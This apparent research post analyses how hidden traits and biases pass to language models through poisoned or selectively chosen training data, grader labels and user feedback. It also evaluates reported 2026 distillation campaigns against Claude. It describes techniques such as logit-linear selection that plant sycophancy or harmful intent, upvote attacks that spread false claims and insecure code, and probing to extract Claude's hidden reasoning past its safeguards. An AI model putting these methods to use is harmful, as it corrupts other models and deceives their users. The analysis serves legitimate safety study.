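Phantom Transfer supports the first part of the effect premise, that training can change the downstream model as intended. It shows that a chosen sentiment can pass from one company's model to another's through answers that look harmless. The teacher can be a model that outsiders reach through an API, such as GPT-4.1. But an adversary could not rely on getting a particular result. The same method's results ranged from 6% to 96%, and according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, another LessWrong post,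 researchers cannot reliably predict which hidden traits a given training process will pass on.

The experiments also offer little evidence that steering needs a tendency map. In Phantom Transfer, the teacher favoured Reagan because of its system prompt, which anyone can write without first measuring what the target prefers. A map might help a developer spot a hidden trait that came from the target's own training, but researchers deliberately gave most of these teachers exaggerated preferences. The traits were also simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call favourite animals and trees simplistic and want research on more complex traits.

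Hiding the trait is useful only when someone else might inspect the data, for example when an adversary publishes a dataset and hopes other developers will use it. But any clean data those developers mix in weakens the effect.

These experiments provide the least evidence on whether the change would last. Draganov and colleagues normally tested their student models after two passes through the poisoned data, and did not study reinforcement learning. Later training of a commercial model might leave a liking for Reagan unchanged, just as it might leave a wrong name unchanged, but it could also weaken a preference that depends on small details of wording and context.

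## Using measured tendencies to choose what another model learns

With Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues steered student models without measuring the teacher's behavior. A tendency map is useful only if it helps an adversary choose better training data or rewards than they could without it.

An adversary training its own model can choose which answers the model learns from, or use the target model as a grader. To change someone else's model, the adversary has to influence its training through public data or user feedback.

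### Picking from a teacher's answers

A developer can steer a student model by collecting several answers to each prompt and training only on the one that shows the desired trait most strongly. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM See, LLM Do* on two open models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They took ten answers to each prompt from Llama 2, scored them automatically and kept the longest, the least toxic or the one with the most varied vocabulary, depending on the experiment. For comparison, they trained other students on an answer picked at random from the same ten.

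| Student and trait | Before training | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, length in tokens | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Mixtral, length in tokens | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Llama 2, variety of vocabulary | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Mixtral, variety of vocabulary | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama 2, worst-case toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral, worst-case toxicity | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

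Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length, but nearly all of the increase came from simply training on Llama 2's answers. Selecting for length added only 23 tokens. For toxicity, selection accounted for almost all of the change. When the candidates came from five different models, selecting for length left Llama 2's answers slightly shorter than random selection did, at an average of 326 tokens compared with 344.

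This method uses only the text of the answers, so it would work through an API that returns nothing else. It doesn't need a tendency map either, because the developer scores each answer after collecting it, but a map could make the collection cheaper. If a teacher shows the wanted trait in 5% of its answers to some kind of prompt, ten answers have a 40% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At a rate of 30%, the chance is 97%. A developer who measured a few teachers first could buy answers from the one that shows the trait most often.

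Shimabucoro and colleagues also found that a teacher's profile can be a poor predictor of its student's. They trained students on ordinary answers to neutral prompts, without selecting for any trait, then tested the students for social bias. After Llama 2 13B was trained on answers from Llama 2 7B, its disability bias score rose from 7.71% to 13.88%. In other cases, a student's bias scores fell even though its teacher's were higher. The training answers were not about these subjects, so the results fit the earlier finding that a student resembles its teacher mostly on prompts like those in the training set.

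### Logit-linear selection

Selection can also work when no single answer visibly shows the trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which picks examples from an existing preference dataset. Each entry in such a dataset has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers often train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

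The method needs a scoring model and a system prompt *s* that describes the wanted trait, such as a love of owls. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y⁺* and rejected answer *y⁻*, the weight is

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

The first bracket is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one when the scoring model has the trait prompt. The second is its lead without the prompt. If the lead is 3.0 with the prompt and 1.0 without it, the weight is 2.0. The trait prompt has strengthened the model's preference for *y⁺*, so training on this pair should push a student slightly towards the trait. If the prompt had cut the lead to 0.5, the weight would be −0.5, and training on the pair should push the student away from it. The researchers rank all the pairs by weight, adjusted for answer length, and keep the top ones.

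Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by treating each system prompt and each example as a list of numbers, or vector. Multiplying the two vectors gives approximately the log probability of the answer under that prompt. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but almost every one leans slightly towards or away from the owl prompt. If each example moves a student by 0.01 units in one direction or the other, 10,000 random examples mostly cancel out and typically leave it about one unit from where it started, while 10,000 that all lean the same way move it 100 units.

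The researchers used the method to make student models favour a particular animal, adopt the persona of an evil ruler, or reply in a language that didn't appear in the training data. They first removed examples directly related to the wanted behaviour, according to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by one of the researchers. The selected data also worked on students from other model families, which the lists of numbers in the original subliminal learning experiments did not do reliably.

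Hu and colleagues repeated the test with two undesirable traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a wish to harm people. They started with 740,000 pairs from a public dataset called Tulu 2.5, cut every answer to its first 20 tokens, and kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest weights for each trait. The scoring model was OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained five students on the selected pairs: another copy of OLMo-2-1B and four larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

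The sycophancy test consisted of 500 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer, sometimes a wrong one. A sycophantic model is much more accurate when the suggestion is right than when it's wrong. Students trained on the selected pairs showed more of the chosen trait than both the original model and a student trained on 25,000 random pairs. The effect also appeared in students unrelated to the scoring model.

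The method doesn't work on every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pairs in which a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one. Training on the 25,000 pairs with the highest weights for sycophancy raised students' sycophancy by less than three percentage points compared with training on random pairs. The method did work on Tulu 2.5. Blank and colleagues think sycophancy was present throughout the first dataset, so selecting pairs made little difference.

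A small dataset also gives an adversary fewer pairs to choose from. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes selecting pairs from four other collections. The researchers kept only the top 5% of positively weighted pairs from Stack Exchange, but kept every positively weighted pair from OpenAssistant.

The effect of LoRA rank, which sets how many weights this form of fine-tuning trains, also differs between the two kinds of data. With number lists, models trained at low rank picked up a preference from less data than models trained at high rank. With pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, Feng found that transfer grew with rank. A developer therefore can't assume that training more weights will keep such traits out.

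### Learning from a grader

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, which could pass on Claude's preferences through the scores alone.

A small bias in the grader can become a large one in the student. Suppose a grader choosing between two equally good answers has a 60% chance of picking the one that opens with a compliment, or odds of 1.5 to 1. DPO's β setting controls how far the student can move from its starting point, with lower values allowing more movement. If the student fitted the grader's choices perfectly, training would multiply its odds of opening with a compliment by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A student that opened 10% of its answers with a compliment before training would open about 86% of them that way afterward.

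Real training rarely fits the labels so closely, and other differences between the answers would complicate the result. A 60% preference is easy to overlook when reading a few grades, but estimating it to within five percentage points would take only about 385 comparisons. An adversary could use that estimate to correct the grades, or to keep a bias it wanted.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model can pass on a preference unrelated to the answers it grades. The student, an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers, and a second copy acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more probable each continuation became when the judge's system prompt told it to love cats. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest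 as rejected, then trained the student on those pairs.

The student trained on numbers it had written itself, and the judge only labeled them. After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.47 points higher than that of a control model trained with a neutral judge. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was 7.87 points lower than the control's. With the original labels, the effect was stronger for lions, at 9.51 points. The effect was weakest overall for pandas. A second round of grading and training strengthened the effect in some cases.

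This shows that labels alone can carry a hidden preference, but it is weaker evidence of what an adversary could do through an API. The judge and the student were copies of the same model, and the main experiment used the judge's token probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt with judges that write out their choice. As in most subliminal learning experiments, the researchers also gave the judge its preference rather than discovering one it already had.

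Graders' existing tendencies matter, including a tendency to favor models trained on their own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then had these teachers judge contests between the students. Their bias score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that both judges in a pair give that student. If GPT-4o gave its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above it. The table gives the bias for each pair of judges, averaged over the two judges and two sets of test questions.

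| Judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large for two pairs and close to zero for the third, so an adversary would have to measure whether a particular grader favoured its student. The bias also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. Li and colleagues studied how judges score finished students and didn't test what happens when a developer uses those scores as rewards. Doing so would presumably strengthen the habits the student had already copied.

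A student model can also pick up a teacher model's preferences in grading answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that training a student on a teacher's answers made the two models agree up to 13.2 percentage points more often on which of two answers was better. The student's base model still influenced its preferences more than the training data did.

In many systems, a grader's choices affect the student less directly, because the developer first trains a reward model to predict those choices and then trains the student to earn high scores from the reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows how reversing a label shifts the reward model's training, but notes that this doesn't guarantee a similar shift in the final student. Using a reward model therefore makes it harder to predict how a biased grader will affect the student.

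### Feedback and public data

An outsider can sometimes change a model without running any training. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, a user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when the model picks it. The amount of feedback needed depended heavily on what the researchers wanted the model to do.

The attack was easiest with multiple-choice questions. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the share of answers that endorsed an invented animal rose from 5% to 51%. It reached 65% when the attacker's prompts included a question like the ones in the test. For fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of times the model picked the false headline from 34% to 73%.

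Answers to open questions were much harder to change. In tests with up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to what it had said before about invented animals and financial news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it produced the false claim in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of open coding answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it replace what it knows.

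The training method may also matter. Those results come from a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the researchers reported 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. These results look much weaker, though the researchers call them comparable.

Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does little to cancel them.

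The attack needs very little mapping. Hillel and colleagues checked that GPT-5 would also follow the instruction to choose at random, and it produced the false statement in about 43% of 150 answers. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is good enough for this purpose. The researchers did not test whether votes could change GPT-5.

Outsiders can also try to influence what a model learns by poisoning public data. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), poisoned pre-training data can make a model favour a chosen product or factual claim in comparisons, even on prompts that were not in the poisoned data. The bias affected all users and survived later training meant to make the model a safe assistant. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend their product could try this without knowing how any existing model behaves.

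### What a tendency map adds

Logit-linear selection is the strongest objection to the usefulness premise, because it is the most flexible steering method described here and doesn't involve probing a target. It requires a scoring model that gives the probability of every token in answers someone else wrote. The APIs of the leading closed models generally don't provide these probabilities, but an adversary can download an open model instead. The one Hu and colleagues used is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and the data selected with it still affected larger, unrelated students. The trait being taught came from a sentence or two that anyone could write.

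The best evidence for the other side comes from Blank and colleagues, who measured how often teacher models gave in to users and predicted their students' behavior from those rates. They gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged every answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook gave a different answer. A model's sycophancy rate was the share of challenges after which it switched to a wrong answer. These tests need only text, so an adversary could run them through an API. At the Fable 5.2 prices quoted earlier, 12,000 calls with 200 input tokens and 20 output tokens each would cost about $29 if the model answered without reasoning.

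The researchers then trained 15 students with DPO. For each student, one teacher wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. If the first teacher's sycophancy rate is *s₁* and the second's is *s₂*, their predictor was

ln(s₁ / s₂)

This is zero when the teachers are equally sycophantic, positive when the first is more sycophantic, and negative when it is less sycophantic. It explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates. The ratio matters because DPO teaches the student whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A teacher that gives in 20% of the time should therefore pass on far more sycophancy when paired with one that gives in 1% of the time than when paired with an equally sycophantic teacher.

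In the most striking case, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Before this training, the student gave in about 12% of the time. Training raised that to 35% when the larger model's answers were preferred and lowered it to 0.6% when the smaller model's were. Hardly any of the training data involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in, so the student must have picked up the tendency from subtler differences between the answers.

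In the standard process for building OLMo-3-7B, an open model, sycophancy rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and stayed level through the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that followed. Removing up to 60,000 of the preference pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the sycophancy.

But the result doesn't show that the adversary needs a map. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so someone who knew only the teachers' sizes might have made many of the same choices. Measuring sycophancy would be more useful if two teachers of similar ability differed in it. The prediction applies to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers fine-tuned a student on only the preferred answers, as in ordinary distillation, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. The students had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the study measured one kind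 of sycophancy.

A map could help an adversary choose prompts as well as teachers. Phantom Transfer worked best with open-ended prompts, but an adversary could act on that finding without probing any model. It would need to measure the particular target to learn which subjects bring out a trait often enough to be worth paying for, or which legitimate questions the target refuses. But collecting the answers and filtering them may work almost as well as measuring first, as with the refusals of harmless Rust questions.

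Measurement is most clearly needed to check the result. Shimabucoro and colleagues found unexpected changes, which is why a developer should test a student for more than the trait it wanted. The adversary can run these tests as often as it likes, because the student is on its own machines. It needs a map of the target only to measure how closely the student resembles it, which matters for a substitute model but much less for a product.

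### An experiment that would isolate the map

None of the studies described here carried out the whole process: probing a closed model through its API, using the results to choose training data, and giving another model a tendency chosen in advance. Blank and colleagues came closest, but they used open models as teachers. They also trained students on a range of pairs to find the relationship between the rates, rather than setting a target rate and using the measurements to reach it.

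A direct test would give several groups of developers the same base model and the same goal, for example a student that gives in to mistaken users 30% of the time. Each group would have 100,000 queries to spend on a choice of closed teachers:

- One group spends 10,000 queries measuring the teachers on different kinds of prompts, uses the map to choose among them, and spends the rest collecting answers.
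- Another makes no map. It picks a teacher by size and reputation, spends all its queries on answers, and filters them with the same scoring program as the first group.
- A third follows the first group's procedure, but the organisers secretly shuffle the results between teachers, so its map is wrong.
- The last group doesn't query the closed teachers at all. It uses an open model with a system prompt, or logit-linear selection on public data.

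The organisers would then measure how close each student came to 30% on new questions, what else about it had changed, and whether the tendency persisted after reinforcement learning. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 35% rate takes about 1,400 answers from each student. Because results can vary so much between training runs, each group would also have to train several students and repeat the exercise with other traits.

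The map would have proved useful if the first group came closer to the goal than both the second and third. If only the third group did worse than the first, the map would contain real information, but a developer could do without it. If the last group matched the first, an adversary with this goal would not need to probe the closed models.

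## What the disclosed campaigns of 2024 to 2026 show

Nobody has published such a test, but several Chinese AI companies have reportedly collected far more answers from American models than any experiment has. Most of the evidence comes from the American companies and the US government. A company that runs a model can see the queries, the answers and details of the accounts involved. It usually can't see how the answers are used afterwards, so most claims about training are inferences.

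### Anthropic's February 2026 report

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers.

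MiniMax sent more than 13 million of the queries, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot sent 3.4 million on similar skills, as well as data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek sent about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total. It had Claude grade answers against written criteria, write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and produce politically safe alternatives to sensitive questions.

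Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, account metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic also used it to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the records.

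OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. In a February 12 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, TechInformed reports. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. This adds some support to the earlier accusation, although OpenAI competes with DeepSeek too.

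The query pattern is fairly good evidence that the laboratories wanted training data, because an ordinary customer has little reason to send variations of one request tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was apparently training, and found that the campaign's timing matched the company's published product plans.

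When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This looks like bulk copying. MiniMax seems to have wanted answers from the strongest model available, regardless of that model's other tendencies.

### Larger campaigns in mid-2026

Later disclosures involved far more queries. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, according to Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million, over a partly overlapping period.

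The new figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Collecting reasoning traces to fine-tune its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Saving answers to its own customers' requests; collecting reasoning traces |
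| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | The same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning traces, grading answers, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Repairing training examples, judging answers |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million a day.

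Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies without telling them. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but didn't show the customers Claude's answers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

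The September report also gives more detail on how the laboratories used Claude to improve data they already had. Over ten days in June, Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million requests, most of them to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. It also had Claude judge answers and decide which training examples to keep. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of imagined conversations between a developer and a model.

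Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. Some laboratories may have revealed their plans through their use of Claude. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor training runs, so Anthropic could have seen where the data was going. It would still have had to estimate how much the data improved the finished model.

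Campaigns against other American companies appear smaller in the published figures. CNAS reports that Google found more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract reasoning, but did not explicitly identify who was behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt to extract hidden reasoning, which began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations to make the models reproduce that reasoning in readable form.

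According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, an average of only four each. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number had reached 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

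OpenAI was suitably cautious in describing the activity as "consistent with" adversarial distillation. It had seen people extract reasoning, most likely to train other models, but its account gives no evidence about what any student model learned. The campaign aimed to collect reasoning text, and there is no sign that the operators were surveying how the models behave.

### The US government's advisory

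*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

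The agencies base that conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows only how much a company collected. The company could discard most of the billions of tokens it collected, or find that they improved only a few skills. The agencies also don't explain how they know which answers each model was trained on.

Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the 12 existed. Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, all after the period the agencies give.

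The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until December, so it could have used answers from Sonnet 4.5 to train the last of these. In that case, the agencies gave the wrong end date and used two names for several models. The list would still not be evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1. Yet the agencies also say that distillation helped to produce R1 and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is therefore misleading.

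The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without unauthorized access, so its inclusion suggests that the agencies didn't carefully separate permitted from forbidden distillation.

These errors don't show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic's reports are more specific and support several of the same accusations. But the agencies may not be an independent source for those accusations, since Caixin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation.

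China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9, saying they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Some American companies partly agree. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection, as Caixin also reports. Neither the ministry's statement nor the letter addresses the fraudulent accounts.

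### Whether Claude Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3

The agencies' most disputed claim is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation on July 22, days after K3's release. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3.

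The main objection is that Moonshot didn't have enough time. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. But Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use on June 9, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and a Chinese news report dates K3's release to July 17, so Moonshot may have had more than five weeks.

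Five weeks is still very short for training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a rough figure for a single training run. But five weeks might be long enough to collect answers and add a round of fine-tuning near the end of training. Alibaba's traffic shows that a company can collect millions of answers in a few days.

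Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models. Even a late contribution is unlikely, because developers mainly use another model's answers in an early round of fine-tuning, and Fable 5's answers would have arrived after most of the training was over.

Anthropic's account doesn't support the claim either. Anthropic describes Moonshot's activities at length and says that nearly all the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus models. It also says that only one of the misuse cases in its report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies might know of queries that Anthropic couldn't see, for example through a cloud company that also sells Claude, but they haven't said so.

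Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, as saying on July 21 that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Huang said a new optimiser let the company get as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as it would otherwise get from 40 trillion. The article also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release on other grounds, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

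Huang's denial that K3 is a copy of an existing model doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from Claude, because a company can design a better architecture and also fine-tune on Claude's answers. The evidence that Moonshot collected answers from Claude is much stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 shaped K3.

### How much the copying helped

CNAS argues that the companies wouldn't keep doing this if it didn't work. They are technically skilled and compete in a harsh market, so spending so much effort on a useless technique would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also points to Chinese researchers who have said their industry relies on shortcuts, and to China's small market for expert-written training data, which may leave developers with few other sources.

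The argument about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the gain is large, because distillation is cheap. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the Fable 5.2 prices quoted earlier, those tokens would cost between $1.2 million (150 billion, all input) and $16 million (400 billion, all output). The actual prices would have differed, and some proxy services pay with stolen cards. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training would pay that much for a fairly small improvement.

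CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1. It says the estimate would be larger by "orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three laboratories. An equal division would give each laboratory 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. But the division was far from equal. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they would contain only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The comparison fits MiniMax much better.

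CNAS admits that it can't measure the gain directly. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training data contained little about those subjects. That would be important if true, but Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe the experiments.

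Epoch AI tried to use public examples to estimate how much distillation helps. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, which then reached scores on a mathematics test that would otherwise have required perhaps hundreds of times more pre-training compute (Epoch AI says "multiple orders of magnitude"). On a test of graduate-level science, the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens.

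From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation alone would not let them catch up. A company that cared about only a few skills could reduce its compute by more. CNAS cites Epoch AI's work to support its own position, so the two are not independent evidence.

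These examples probably make distillation look more effective than it would be for an outsider, because DeepSeek had complete access to its own model's reasoning. Someone distilling Claude usually gets only final answers and whatever reasoning they can extract. The size of the model being trained also matters. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics test, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

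Lambert thinks the gain from distillation is shrinking. When developers did less reinforcement learning, a model's final performance depended more on supervised fine-tuning, and therefore on the teacher's answers. Now models learn much more from their own attempts at problems. He expects distillation to remain useful when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research physics, because a small set of good answers can get the student started.

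He also doubts that using Claude as a grader made much difference, because DeepSeek collected few grading samples and probably used them to start an internal model or run a small experiment. The September figures weaken this point. Zhipu alone sent Claude millions of requests in ten days. Most were for cleaning data, but Zhipu also used Claude to grade. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests were for grading, or whether the grades affected the reinforcement learning of a released model.

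The growth in traffic suggests that the laboratories still find distillation worthwhile. This is compatible with Lambert's view, because distillation can become less important to the final model and still be worth a few million dollars. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much stronger, and neither Epoch AI's estimate nor Lambert's account supports it.

### DeepSeek's politically sensitive questions

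The clearest sign of steering in any of the campaigns comes from a small part of DeepSeek's campaign. Anthropic saw DeepSeek ask Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek "likely" did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic saw the requests and presumably Claude's replies, but it inferred the purpose of the requests and reports nothing about their effect. It also doesn't say how many of these requests there were, giving only a total of about 150,000 for all of DeepSeek's activity.

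The purpose depends partly on what DeepSeek did with the alternatives. Suppose the original question is why the government imprisoned a dissident, and Claude turns it into a general question about the country's legal system. DeepSeek could pair the original question with an answer to the safer one, and a student model trained on many such pairs would learn to change the subject. DeepSeek could also replace the sensitive questions in a dataset so that its staff could use the rest. The student would then get less practice on those topics, but the training wouldn't directly teach it to avoid them.

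If Anthropic is right about the purpose, this was steering, because DeepSeek chose the tendency in advance and selected data to produce it. But DeepSeek decided what counted as safe and Claude wrote to its instructions, so the tendency didn't come from Claude. DeepSeek only needed to know that Claude would do the job, which it could learn from a few trial requests, so a map of Claude's political opinions would have been of little use.

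The effect would be hard to detect from outside. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives more often than American models did, but repeating a narrative is different from changing the subject. Even a model that always changed the subject could have learned to do so from material written by DeepSeek's own staff, since a Chinese company has reasons to train its models this way with or without access to Claude.

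DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader is also closer to steering than bulk copying is, because the written criteria let DeepSeek decide what Claude should reward. Anthropic doesn't report that DeepSeek measured or corrected Claude's own biases as a grader.

### Signs of mapping

The best example of probing before collection comes from a laboratory that Anthropic doesn't name. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to try to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

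This matches much of the larger claim. The laboratory probed the target, learned how it tended to respond, and used the results to get training data it couldn't otherwise have obtained. But it was mapping a weakness in Claude's defences, and there is no sign that it used the results to decide what tendencies its own model should have.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu came closer to using a map of models' tendencies to choose a teacher model. The company wanted to improve its model's hacking skills and first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards hindered the work. Zhipu employees then used another American company's top model to solve hacking challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. According to Anthropic, they switched expressly because they judged those models to have weaker safeguards.

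Knowing how readily each model refused therefore affected what went into the training data, and possibly how readily the student would refuse. But Zhipu didn't need a systematic survey to learn this, because its researchers would have noticed when Fable kept blocking their work. A permissive GLM 5.3 also wouldn't show that the change of teacher mattered, because CAISI had already found that the earlier GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-development tasks.

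The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies also check the quality of the answers they receive to find out whether the provider has started to interfere with them, as the agencies advise providers to do. For this, the companies need to know how the target model normally answers, but the check serves only to protect their supply of data.

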